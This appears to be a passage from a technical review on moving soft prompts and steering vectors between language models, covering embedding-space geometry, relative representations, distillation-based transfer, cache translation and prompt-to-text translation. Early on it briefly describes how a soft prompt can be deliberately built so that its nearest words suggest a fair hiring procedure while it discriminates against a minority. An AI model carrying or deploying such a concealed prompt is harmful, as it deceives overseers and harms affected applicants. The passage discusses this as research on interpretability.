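Khashabi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many points in a region of the embedding space. The prompt also enters before the first layer, so small differences within that region can grow as they pass through the network. The effect should then be stronger in larger models, and it was. The loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts had less freedom, and with four vectors the overlap stayed below 60%.

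Khashabi and colleagues were looking for misleading prompts and started training at the chosen text, so they did not show that ordinary training produces them. But anyone can build one deliberately, and the paper gives the example of a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority while its nearest words describe a fair procedure. Nearest words are therefore poor evidence of what a soft prompt does, even when they make sense.

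A soft prompt may still have a meaning that words can express. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) tried to read the prompt after the model had processed it. The researchers took the hidden states that the prompt produced at some layer and inserted them into a second run of the same model, at placeholder tokens following several examples of task descriptions. The model then generated its own description. For a film-review prompt in Llama 2, it wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions improved as the prompts' accuracy rose.

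A soft prompt can thus encode a recognisable task even when the words nearest to its vectors do not indicate that task. But reading the task from the vectors depends on the layers of the model that the prompt was made for, so it does not show whether the same vectors would encode the same task in another model.

Waywardness may also explain why transfer is hard. If many different prompts solve a task equally well in the source model, training arrives at one of them partly by chance. That prompt's accidental features do no harm in the source model but may matter in the target model.

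### Text prompts that transfer

Prompts made of real tokens transfer much better than copied soft prompts, even when they make no sense to humans. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to choose a prompt's tokens one by one, and rewarded it when a frozen language model classified examples correctly. The resulting prompts were mostly gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used to rewrite the sentiment of a sentence.

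Deng and colleagues moved two-token prompts for classifying film reviews between seven models, three from the RoBERTa family and four from the GPT-2 family. A prompt optimised for GPT-2 medium scored 90.5% in RoBERTa-large, almost the same as the 90.7% for RoBERTa-large's own prompt. The loss was larger in the other direction. RoBERTa-large's prompt scored 78.8% in GPT-2 large, compared with 88.1% for GPT-2 large's own prompt. The worst pairing scored 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

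These scores overstate the prompt's contribution, because a review already contains words that point toward "great" or "terrible". Factual questions are a harder test. For these, Rakotonirina and colleagues used AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses gradients to choose five tokens. BERT-base's text prompts scored 32.3% in RoBERTa-base, where copied soft prompts had scored at most 2.3%. RoBERTa-base's own AutoPrompt prompts scored 39.6%, and manual prompts scored 26.4%. Average accuracy over 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5% when a second model, T5-large, selected among the tokens that BERT-base proposed.

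Failing to look for readable prompts only partly explains the gibberish. When Patel and colleagues added a small reward for likely word sequences to the RLPrompt method, accuracy on film reviews fell from 81% to 71%, and the prompts still had nothing to do with films.

A text prompt transfers between models because each model looks up the tokens in its own embedding table. The word "Compare" has quite different coordinates in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but each model has a row for it. A soft prompt's vectors do not correspond to any row, but a description of where they lie relative to the rows can be used in any model that shares those tokens.

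### Describing a vector by its angles to known words

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, developed this kind of description for neural networks in general. They choose a set of anchors, which are inputs that both networks can represent, and replace each vector by the list of its similarities to them. For a vector p and anchors a₁ to a_k, the relative representation is

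r(p) = (cos(p, a₁), cos(p, a₂), …, cos(p, a_k)).

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors. Rotating or reflecting the whole space doesn't change these angles, and neither does multiplying every vector by the same positive number. If two networks differ only in these ways, they give the same list for the same input.

Moschella and colleagues tested this on Word2Vec and FastText, two older systems that assign a fixed vector to each word. They compared about 20,000 words, using 300 random words as anchors. A word's original vectors in the two systems had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. Its relative representations had an average similarity of 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the word itself.

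Shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes the angles between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), whose cosine is 60/61, or about 0.98. Moschella and colleagues argue that normalisation inside networks usually keeps the vectors centred, but their method assumes this about the models and does not ensure it.

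### Encoding the prompt and searching for its counterpart

Wu and colleagues applied relative representations to soft prompts. Their anchors are the 17,230 tokens that the models' vocabularies share. They compute the cosine between each prompt vector and every anchor in the source model, keep the 8,192 largest values and set the rest to zero.

This gives a description of the vector but not yet a vector that the target can use. To find one, they start from a random point q in the target's embedding space and adjust it by gradient steps to

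maximise cos(r_source(p), r_target(q)) over q.

They repeat the search for each vector in the prompt. The search needs only the two embedding tables, so it doesn't run the target's layers or use labelled examples.

Suppose two shared tokens serve as anchors, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the source model, and the prompt is the single vector (0.6, 0.8). The prompt has length 1, so its cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. In the target model, the same tokens have the embeddings (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the search looks for a vector with the same cosines. A vector (x, y) of length 1 has a cosine of y with the first token and −x with the second. Setting y = 0.6 and −x = 0.8 gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is the source prompt after the quarter turn that relates the two models. The copied vector (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.8 and −0.6 in the target model, so it points away from the second token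 instead of toward it.

The vector (−8, 6) would match just as well, because cosines ignore length. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale the result at the end. They subtract the mean of all the numbers in the new prompt, divide by their standard deviation σ_q, and give them the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the target's word embeddings:

q′ = σ · (q − μ_q) / σ_q + μ.

In the example, two numbers are enough to match two cosines exactly. A real target vector has to match thousands of cosines with only 128 to 1,280 numbers, depending on the model. So a near-perfect match is possible only if the shared words are arranged in nearly the same way in both models, at least in the part of the space where the prompt lies.

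### Results on factual questions

Wu and colleagues trained a five-vector prompt for each of LAMA's 41 relations on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They transferred the prompts among these four models and to two versions of ALBERT, whose token embeddings have only 128 numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts from the two base models, with manual prompts and soft prompts trained on the target model for comparison. "Both" means the search matched the two source prompts at once.

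| Target | Manual prompt | Target's own soft prompt | From BERT-base | From RoBERTa-base | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.64 | 50.56 | – | 31.33 | – |
| BERT-large | 32.22 | 51.97 | 31.40 | 27.52 | 32.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 20.48 | 46.24 | 17.68 | – | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.59 | 41.06 | 21.07 | 25.09 | 25.26 |
| ALBERT-base | 18.63 | 42.98 | 20.83 | 26.11 | 27.13 |
| ALBERT-large | 24.44 | 43.78 | 16.80 | 24.72 | 26.54 |

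BERT-base's prompts scored 0.11% in RoBERTa-base when copied directly and 17.68% after the search. In BERT-large, they reached 31.40% after the search, compared with 51.97% for BERT-large's own soft prompts. Relative to a random prompt's score of 0%, the ten transfers from a single base model recovered 38% to 62% of the score from direct tuning.

Wu and colleagues write that prompts from the base models beat manual prompts. Their figures show this in only five of the ten cases, four of them with RoBERTa-base as the source. In BERT-large, for example, the manual prompt scored slightly higher, at 32.22%.

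Always naming the most common answer for each relation is a tougher baseline than a random prompt. It would score 26.91% on the version of the test that Rakotonirina and colleagues used, and only three of the ten transfers exceed that. The comparison is rough, because they filtered the facts differently and manual prompts did a few points better on their version. Still, some of the transferred prompts may give the target model little more information than that the answer is a city, or is probably French. Even this information must have come from the source prompt, since nothing else in the procedure involves the facts.

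These results are better evidence of shared structure than those from Su and colleagues' task-tuned projectors, which could learn a good prompt from labelled examples. The search by relative position cannot learn a prompt this way. A prompt also cannot score 20% or 30% on this test just by disturbing the model in some general way.

### How much the encoding loses

Wu and colleagues also ran prompts through the procedure and back into their source model. BERT-base's accuracy fell only from 50.56% to 49.82%, and the other three source models lost less than two points each. The list of cosines, together with the standard rescaling, therefore preserves nearly everything that matters in a prompt. The much larger losses between models must come from differences in how the models arrange the shared words or in how their later layers use the same position.

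The same check casts doubt on one of the comparisons. Wu and colleagues report that their method beats a neural projector, and it did so in nine of the ten transfers from the base models. They trained this projector to turn the source's embeddings of the shared words into the target's. When BERT-base was both source and target, the projector only had to return its input unchanged, but accuracy dropped from 50.56% to 26.82%. With BERT-large it dropped from 51.97% to 4.77%. Since the projector failed at this simpler task, its losses in transfers between different models are little evidence of whether a good map exists. A linear map would have been a fairer baseline, since it can return its input exactly.

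For every pairing of source and target models, accuracy in the target rose during the search as the match between the two lists of cosines improved. This supports the idea that relative position encodes the task, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any search that starts from random vectors and ends at useful ones would show both improving together. It also does not show that the pairs of models with the closest final match transfer best.

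### Larger sources and combined sources

Prompts from the larger models transferred worse. Those from BERT-large scored between 8% and 27% in other models, and those from RoBERTa-large between 3% and 12%. Wu and colleagues connect this with waywardness. A larger model can solve the same task in more ways, so the prompt that training happens to find is more specific to that model.

Two large models are limited evidence, but text prompts show a similar pattern. Across 15 source models, Rakotonirina and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between a model's size and the accuracy its prompts lost on other models. Deng and colleagues also found that performance dropped sharply when they used prompts from larger models on smaller ones. Since text prompts do not depend on matching coordinates, a mismatch between embedding spaces cannot fully explain the pattern.

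If part of a prompt is specific to its source model, combining prompts from several models should dilute that part. Wu and colleagues tested this by searching for target vectors that match two source prompts at once. Prompts from BERT-base and BERT-large together scored 27.6% in RoBERTa-base, compared with 17.7% and 7.6% separately. Combining prompts from BERT-base and RoBERTa-base helped less, scoring one to two points above the better source in the ALBERT models.

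### GPT-2 and the limits of cosine similarity

All these models fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2, like most current language models, predicts the next word from the preceding ones. In a preliminary test, Wu and colleagues moved RoBERTa-base's prompts into three sizes of GPT-2, where they scored about 14%. Manual prompts scored 5% to 10%, and GPT-2's own soft prompts scored 32% to 34%. BERT-base's prompts did worse than RoBERTa-base's, and in GPT-2 large they scored below the manual prompts.

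Transfer from GPT-2 mostly failed. Prompts from its small and medium versions scored less than 7% in BERT-base and less than 1% in RoBERTa-base, and Wu and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Always giving the most common answer would have scored higher than every transfer to or from GPT-2.

Later work on relative representations points to one possible difficulty. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states for whole sentences in TinyLlama, a small Gemma model and two sizes of GPT-2. They used each sentence's relative representation in one model to find the same sentence in another. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the closest match was the right sentence less than 2% of the time in 11 of 12 model pairings.

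They then changed both parts of the method. Each new anchor was a weighted average of many sentences, and a new similarity measure replaced the cosine:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the model's average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Subtracting μ undoes a shift such as the (5, 5) above, and Σ⁻¹ undoes stretching. In its exact form, the measure gives the same value after any invertible affine change of coordinates. The right sentence now came first 82% to 96% of the time.

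The same models therefore look almost unrelated under one measure and closely matched under another. So a poor match between lists of cosines is not evidence that two models share no structure, because their structures may differ only by a shift and some stretching, which can change the cosines. Svendsen and colleagues worked with hidden states and did not transfer any prompts, so their result does not show that using the new measure would have made Wu and colleagues' failed transfers succeed.

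### What small fill-in-the-blank models leave open

The models in Wu and colleagues' experiments date from 2018 or 2019, and the largest has 774 million parameters. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT were also trained partly on the same text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. That overlap could help explain why transfer between them worked, as could regularities that any language model would learn. GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, was the hardest case, but it also differs from the others in how it predicts words.

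Most of the tasks were also simple. LAMA requires a single word, and a prompt that elicits the right kind of word already helps. Wu and colleagues added two classification tasks, which only require a choice among a few labels, with RoBERTa-large as the target. Prompts from RoBERTa-base scored 85% on film reviews and 81% on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, compared with 91% and 85% for the target's own prompts.

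A prompt like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, which changes how a model reasons over a long answer, is much harder to describe as a type of word. It acts mainly through the tokens of the answer, which attend to it as the model writes. Matching its angles to thousands of words might preserve or lose this effect, and experiments with five vectors and one-word answers give little reason to expect either. Transfer also got worse as source models grew, which is another reason for caution. Wu and colleagues note that they intend to tune prompts in a small model and move them to a large one, so weak transfer from large sources need not matter. But their large models, in 2023, had only about 350 million parameters, far fewer than a model considered small today. If prompts become more specific to their source as models grow, prompts from today's small models may transfer badly too.

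## Soft prompts carried by distillation, cache translation and text, 2025 to 2026

Wu and colleagues used only the two models' embedding tables to find a soft prompt's counterpart in another model. Later methods use more of the models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a target prompt to reproduce the source prompt's effect on predictions, translated the internal states that a prompt produces, and turned soft prompts into written instructions. One group copied the vectors into a newer version of a model.

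### Copying a prompt's effect on predictions

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a customer wants a soft prompt for a company's large model but can't send the company the private data needed to train one, and the company doesn't want to hand over its model. The paper's method, POST, has three steps.

First, the company distils a small student from the large model. For Llama2-7b, Wang and colleagues kept the first and last of the 32 layers, along with the embedding table and the final readout, and trained this two-layer model to imitate the full model on text from books. The student has about a tenth of the parameters. The customer then uses its private data to train a soft prompt of 100 vectors on the student, and sends back only the prompt.

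In the last step, the company trains a new prompt for the large model on a public dataset, without using its labels. Write T for the large model's output and S for the student's. For each public text x, training adjusts the new prompt pₜ to match the effect of the customer's prompt pₛ:

minimise (1 − α) · D(T(pₜ, x), S(pₛ, x)) + α · D(T(pₜ, x) − T(x), S(pₛ, x) − S(x)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they differ. The first term makes the large model imitate the prompted student. The second makes it imitate the change that the prompt caused, which matters because a two-layer student often predicts badly. Suppose the prompt raises the student's probability of "positive" from 30% to 60%, and the large model starts at 50%. The first term pulls the large model toward 60%, while the second pulls it toward a similar rise from its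 own starting point.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama2-7b on four classification tasks. Wang and colleagues tried two public datasets for each.

| Private task | No prompt | Student's prompt, copied | Student with its own prompt | POST, better public dataset | POST, other public dataset | Prompt trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.7 | 55.3 | 78.8 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 94.8 |
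| Sentiment of tweets | 44.5 | 41.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 72.0 |
| Television news topics | 76.6 | 54.2 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Opinion phrases | 53.1 | 33.0 | 83.8 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 92.4 |

With the better public dataset, POST recovered 60% to 87% of direct training's improvement over the unprompted model, and with the other, 18% to 66%. It did worse when the model had to write out an answer, recovering only about a quarter of the improvement on extracting a film's director or genre from a description.

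The last step needs little data, and fewer than 100 public texts were enough in a test on news topics. But it needs the large model's gradients for several thousand training steps. For GPT2-XL and the film reviews, training the student's prompt and transferring it took 409 minutes, compared with 2,660 for direct training. Distilling the student took another 1,203 minutes, but the company has to do that only once.

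One result suggests that the public texts themselves don't supply most of the benefit, even though many of the public datasets cover the same kind of task as the private one. With RoBERTa-base as the target and film reviews as the private task, tweets about disasters (85.9%) worked as well as other film reviews (85.2%). The procedure doesn't tell the target which disaster tweets are positive, so it most likely learned about sentiment from the prompted student's predictions. News articles helped much less, giving 76% to 77%, compared with 72% for no prompt.

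Copying the student's prompt into Llama2-7b gave worse results than using no prompt on all four tasks. The student had started with Llama2-7b's embedding table, so mismatched input coordinates can hardly be the main reason. Wang and colleagues also tried Wu and colleagues' search by relative position, using a student whose embedding table they had kept fixed during distillation. The two models' tables were therefore identical, so each vector already had the same cosines in both models and the search had almost nothing to correct. The resulting prompt scored 62.4% on film reviews, well below the unprompted model.

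The two models therefore have the same word embeddings but respond differently to the same soft prompt. This limits the explanation that Rakotonirina and colleagues gave for their distilled students, whose embedding tables also began as copies. A shared table may be necessary for copying a soft prompt to work, but it isn't sufficient when one model has 2 layers and the other has 32. Copying did help slightly in RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, where it raised accuracy on film reviews from 72% to 76%.

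Wang and colleagues trained a second student from the same starting layers and on the same books, but without making it imitate Llama2-7b. Prompts worked about equally well in both students on four of five tasks, but those from the second student transferred less well. They reached 85.4% instead of 90.0% on film reviews, and 70.7% instead of 86.7% on news topics, which is worse than using no prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation helps by aligning the two models' internal features. But the transfer step compares only outputs, so the result could also come from distillation making the models' predictions more alike.

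POST requires two models whose outputs are comparable, and public texts on which the prompt has a visible effect. It doesn't require the models to represent anything in the same way. POST trains the target's prompt anew, as in Su and colleagues' task tuning, but uses the student's predictions instead of labels. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether the numbers in a soft prompt are meaningful only to the model they were trained on.

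### Translating the key-value cache

A soft prompt has to pass through the source model's layers before it affects anything, and one can try to transfer it at that stage. In each layer, the attention part computes a query, a key and a value from every token's hidden state. To process a token with query q, it combines the values vᵢ of the tokens so far, giving more weight to those whose keys kᵢ match the query:

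result = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is here the length of a key. In a model that only looks backward, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. A soft prompt at the start of the input leaves its own keys and values there in every layer, and all its influence on later text goes through them. Anyone who can translate that part of the cache can do without a matching prompt at the target's input.

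Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, trained translators for key-value caches between small models of the Gemma-2 type, with 100 to 400 million parameters. Each model gets one translator into a common space and one out of it, so the number of translators grows in proportion to the number of models. Each translator is a transformer about a quarter the size of its model. In the basic training, the source model processes the beginning of a text, the translators convert its cache, and the target model predicts the rest. Training adjusts the translators to reduce the prediction error and leaves both models frozen.

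Dery and colleagues needed thousands of tasks to include soft prompts, so they wrote 65 prompts by hand and had a Gemini model generate about 6,000 similar ones. A Gemma-2 model then wrote several hundred replies of 30 to 50 words to each prompt. For each task, they trained a soft prompt to make these replies likely, without using the written prompt. They used about 5,800 tasks to train the translators and 200 others to test them. For each test task, they trained a soft prompt only in the source model, translated its cache and measured how well the target model predicted held-out replies.

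The translated prompts did much better than random, untrained prompts and approached the performance of soft prompts trained in the target model, but did not match it. Dery and colleagues show the gap only in a graph, so the share of performance recovered can only be estimated. The translators worked best when they had first learned to translate ordinary text.

As with Su and colleagues' projectors, beating random prompts does not show that the output depends on the input. All the replies came from one kind of model and had similar lengths, so a constant output could beat a random prompt by putting the target model into that general style. The test prompts cover many different tasks, though, so a constant output should fall well short of a prompt trained for each one.

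The results for ordinary text are more informative about shared structure. Dery and colleagues compared several ways to carry a cache between two 200-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting points. For one of the models, the average prediction error was 3.089 with its own cache, 4.941 with the other model's cache copied unchanged, and 3.090 when that cache was passed through a linear map. The linear map therefore lost almost nothing, which fits the view that separately trained models hold the same content in different coordinates. But this map mixes all the layers together and is far less constrained than a rotation. Dery and colleagues also fitted it to reduce the target model's prediction error rather than to match the caches.

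The largest translators brought the error down to 3.056, lower than with the model's own cache. They must be adding something learned in training, so the quality of a translated cache reflects more than agreement between the models. A test with four models gives better evidence that the space is common to all of them. Dery and colleagues fitted translators for a fourth model using only two of the first three, and text caches still passed between the fourth model and the remaining one with only a mild loss.

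All these models shared a vocabulary, and the soft prompt test used two that differed only in their starting points. Dery and colleagues also translated text caches between models with 4 and 16 layers, but did not report a soft prompt test between models of different sizes or families.

### Copying into a newer version

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* returned to direct reuse, loading soft prompts trained for Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B, a later model from the same developer. Qwen3-VL-8B handles images and text, and the prompts, trained on ten examples, help it find objects in photographs, scans and aerial images. A typical prompt has one to three vectors, placed between the image and a text query that names the objects.

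The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them. Averaged over 20 datasets, the copied vectors raised the newer model's score from 9.9 to 10.7, whereas they had raised the original model's score from 10.8 to 14.7. The copied vectors improved the newer model's score on 13 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered it on the other seven, by an average of 3.1.

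Most of the prompts' benefit thus did not transfer. This is still better than the copied prompts' near-zero scores on LAMA, but the two tests aren't comparable. In LAMA, only the soft prompt specified which relation the model should complete. Here the query already names the objects, so the model may be able to answer as usual even with a meaningless vector. A prompt trained for a different dataset would be a good control.

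Direct reuse depends on equal width and similar axes. Similar axes would be expected if the newer embedding table descended from the older one, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it did. The researchers also didn't train prompts in Qwen3.5-9B itself, so there is no native result for calculating recovery.

The copied vectors were compared with a written instruction. Qwen3-VL-8B, with the soft prompt in place, described the objects in each training image, and its answers were condensed into the instruction. In Qwen3.5-9B, the vectors beat the instruction on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The largest difference was on images of lacrosse games, where the vectors scored 17.1 and the instruction 7.1.

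This comparison favors the vectors. The newer model averaged 9.3 with the text and 9.9 with no added instruction, so a method that had no effect would still beat the text. The copied vectors also averaged 11.6 in this comparison but 10.7 in the other, although the procedure should be the same.

The soft prompt also contributed little to the description. The description scored 12.5 in the original model, but the same procedure without the soft prompt produced a text that scored 12.2. Nearly all its value came from summarising the training images, so it is a poor test of how much of the soft prompt can be expressed in words.

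### Training a translator into words

The words nearest a soft prompt are an unreliable guide to what it does, as the work on waywardness showed, but a model can sometimes describe what a prompt does while using it. The Qwen researchers showed this with a small model and ten-vector prompts that made it add or multiply a list of numbers. When they asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it could often name the operation. The model could not always describe a prompt it used well. With one prompt, it gave the right sum for 96% of lists of one-digit numbers but often described the task as continuing a sequence.

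Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a soft prompt of 20 vectors and write a description of its task. The soft prompts came from the unmodified model. They trained the main version of this translator on 539 language tasks, each with ten paraphrases of its instructions, and tested it on 96 others.

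To test whether the descriptions were useful, they gave them to Llama as ordinary prompts. For each task, the translator wrote ten descriptions, and they kept the one that worked best on the training examples. They scored Llama's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer by the longest sequence of words the two share. The descriptions scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.70. Descriptions produced by the method of Ramati and colleagues, which needs no trained translator, reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

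The tasks' true instructions, written by people, scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, and the translator came close to that score. Even a perfect description of the task would therefore leave most of the gap, so it would be wrong to conclude that the translator failed to express the other 68%.

Part of what is missing may be the format of the answer. If the correct answer is "A" and the model writes "The correct answer is A", only one word out of five matches, and the usual balanced version of ROUGE-L gives 0.33. A soft prompt trained on examples gets the model to answer with only the letter. A description of the task could easily include this instruction, but may leave it out.

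Kongsomjit and colleagues also acknowledge that the translator learned from task descriptions, so it can describe what a prompt is for but not how the prompt gets the model to do it. Its output can also be fluent but wrong. For a prompt that rates film reviews on a five-point scale, it described sorting messages into invitations, requests for retweets and other information.

The descriptions transferred easily to another model, working better as prompts for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama. The target model only needs to follow instructions in English, but the translator must be able to interpret the source model's soft prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues assume, without testing, that it would fail on soft prompts from a different model. A translator that worked on those prompts would be good evidence for a shared code.

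### What written instructions leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared their mathematics prompt with written instructions more closely. The student was a language model, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning had made it better at mathematics. They trained the prompt on the teacher's correct answers. In the best run, it raised the student's accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the teacher's 90.2%.

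They then asked how closely the prompted student's predictions follow the teacher's. All the models processed the same 200 solutions written by the teacher, and at every token Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities for the next one. For teacher T and another model A, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at one position is

D(T‖A) = Σ_w T(w) · log(T(w) / A(w)),

summed over all tokens w in the vocabulary. They averaged it over positions and calculated the share of the gap that a prompt closes:

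G = 1 − D(T‖student with prompt) / D(T‖student alone).

Suppose only two continuations are possible. The teacher gives "But" 60% and "Thus" 40%, and the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 · log(3) + 0.4 · log(0.5), or 0.38 with natural logarithms. If a prompt moves the student to 50% each, the divergence falls to 0.02, about 95% lower.

The real soft prompt reduced the average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. A written instruction to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer instruction that also asked for a second method and for edge cases closed 1.6%, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Switching the model to a higher reasoning effort closed none of it.

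The instructions may have been useful despite these low figures. G depends on how closely a model matches the teacher's probabilities at each token, including tokens that reflect the teacher's usual phrasing and layout. A student that followed the instruction and checked its work in its own style could solve more problems and still score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for the instructions, so this remains possible.

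The comparison is also uneven, because the soft prompt was trained on thousands of the teacher's answers, while the instructions were three short texts that no one had optimised. A fairer comparison would use a text prompt tuned to raise G, or a few of the teacher's solutions as examples. The experiment does show that the soft prompt nearly reproduces the teacher's way of writing, while asking for the habit in plain words does not.

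Training barely changed the direction of the prompt's vectors, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the ordinary tokens they started from. Before training, however, the same vectors closed only 2% of the gap. The difference between a nearly useless prompt and a very effective one must therefore lie in an angle of about 2.6 degrees, or in the vectors' lengths. Wu and colleagues' search could easily lose such a small difference.

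Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention to the soft prompt from different parts of the text. The prompt kept 80% of its improvement when only the answer tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. So the prompt works mostly by supplying keys and values that the model uses while writing the answer. Keys and values are also what Dery and colleagues translate.

### Whether words and transfer fail on the same part

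If the part of a soft prompt's effect that words cannot capture were specific to one model, a text description would transfer the prompt as well as any other method. A test would have to measure, for the same prompt, how much of its effect a good description reproduces in the source model and whether the rest survives in a target model. None of these experiments measures both.

The cache experiment doesn't show whether a soft prompt transferred between models can convey more than text, because each of its soft prompts replaces a written prompt, and words could have conveyed most of what the translators did. Kongsomjit and colleagues moved descriptions to another model but not the soft prompts they described, and Zhang and colleagues compared a soft prompt with written instructions within a single model.

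Wang and colleagues compared POST with a method that optimises a text prompt on a small model and gives the text to the large one. With the same two-layer student as the source, POST scored higher on six of seven tasks, including 86% against 68% on long film reviews. POST therefore gave the large model something that those text prompts did not, but this is weak evidence that text could not provide it. A two-layer model may be bad at finding text prompts, and better ones might have matched POST.

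The Qwen experiment comes closest, since it put the same prompts into the same target both as vectors and as text. Its average is hard to interpret for the reasons given above, but the two sports datasets are easier to interpret. On those, the newer model averaged 4.5 with no prompt, about 4.4 with the description and 9.8 with the copied vectors, so the vectors carried over some of what the description had left out. This is weak evidence that the two parts differ, because it rests on only two datasets and on a description that drew little from the soft prompt.

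Another, more general reason to expect a difference is that a description fails when no short text brings out the behaviour, whereas copied vectors fail when the target's layers respond to them differently. Training by POST's method could in principle pass on any habit that shows in a model's predictions, including one that nobody can describe. Trying to transfer the checking habit, either by that method or by translating its cache, would be a good test. Zhang and colleagues tried neither, and expect each new model to need its own prompt, distilled again from a teacher.

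## Steering vectors carried through vocabulary, anchor texts and shared features, 2023 to 2026

Steering vectors are usually added at the middle layers, where two models have no vocabulary rows to line up. One solution is to use regression to fit a map between the models' hidden states. Other researchers have instead described the vector by its relation to something both models share, as Wu and colleagues did for soft prompts. These researchers have used words, a fixed set of texts, and features learned from both models together.

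### A steering matrix for word choice

A language model's final readout has one vector e for each token, called its unembedding vector or output word embedding. The token's score is cᵀe, where c is the final hidden state. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, steered models at this step. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces every e with e + εWe, where W is a trained square matrix and ε sets the strength. The token's score becomes

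cᵀe + ε · cᵀWe.

To make a model less toxic, LM-Steer uses a matrix W trained on labelled comments, so that a positive ε favours harmless text and a negative ε favours toxic text. Adding εWᵀc to the hidden state c instead of changing the word embeddings would give the same scores, so LM-Steer is equivalent to a steering vector that depends on the context. A fixed vector added at this step would give each word the same bonus or penalty in every context.

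To transfer W, Han and colleagues fit a matrix H that turns the target's word embeddings e′ into the source's, so that e ≈ He′. They assume that H also converts the final hidden states, so that c ≈ Hc′. Substituting both into the steering term gives

cᵀWe ≈ (Hc′)ᵀW(He′) = c′ᵀ(HᵀWH)e′.

The target's steering matrix is therefore HᵀWH, which has the right size even if the models differ in width. Han and colleagues fitted H on the top 4,000 words that the two vocabularies share, so the transfer needs no examples of toxic text.

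The assumption about hidden states holds exactly only if H is a rotation or reflection. Suppose the source's embeddings are the target's multiplied by two. Source hidden states half as long as the target's would then give the same scores, but H makes them twice as long, so the steering term is four times too large. Han and colleagues did not restrict H to rotations. They found that large values of the steering strength ε made the target's output unstable, so they reduced it to a tenth of its usual value. They attribute the instability to the lack of an exact linear relation between the two sets of embeddings, but a mismatch in scale may also have contributed.

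They trained W on GPT2-large and transferred it to models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For each prompt they generated 25 continuations and took the highest toxicity score (from 0 to 1), then averaged these scores over prompts. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the transferred matrix and 0.296 with its own, so the transferred matrix achieved about 95% of the reduction. GPT2-medium scored 0.308 with the transferred matrix but 0.215 with its own.

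There is no control, such as a scrambled H, to compare these figures with, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on matching the right words. Toxicity is also a favourable case, because avoiding certain words is often enough to make a text less toxic. Han and colleagues acknowledge that LM-Steer deals with wording and would struggle with things like persuasive techniques that involve reasoning.

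### Carrying ordinary steering vectors through the vocabulary

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues used vocabulary to transfer ordinary steering vectors. Their method, Emb2Emb, samples 100,000 tokens and fits a linear map by least squares from the source model's unembedding vectors to the target's. They apply this map to a steering vector from the source, then add a multiple of the result to the target's hidden states at a chosen layer.

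Lee and colleagues argue that a map between unembedding vectors should work even at a middle layer because the residual stream is a running sum. A vector added at layer 14 is still part of that sum when the model scores the next token, so it raises the scores of tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way, whatever else the later layers do in response.

Lee and colleagues tested the method only between models of the same family, which share a tokenizer. For each pair of models, they first compared the angles between 20,000 token vectors in one model with the angles between the same tokens' vectors in the other. The angles were similar across most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. The larger Llama 3 models keep separate tables for input embeddings and unembeddings, and only the unembeddings matched. The angles in the Gemma 2 models matched poorly, and the researchers did not try to steer those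 models.

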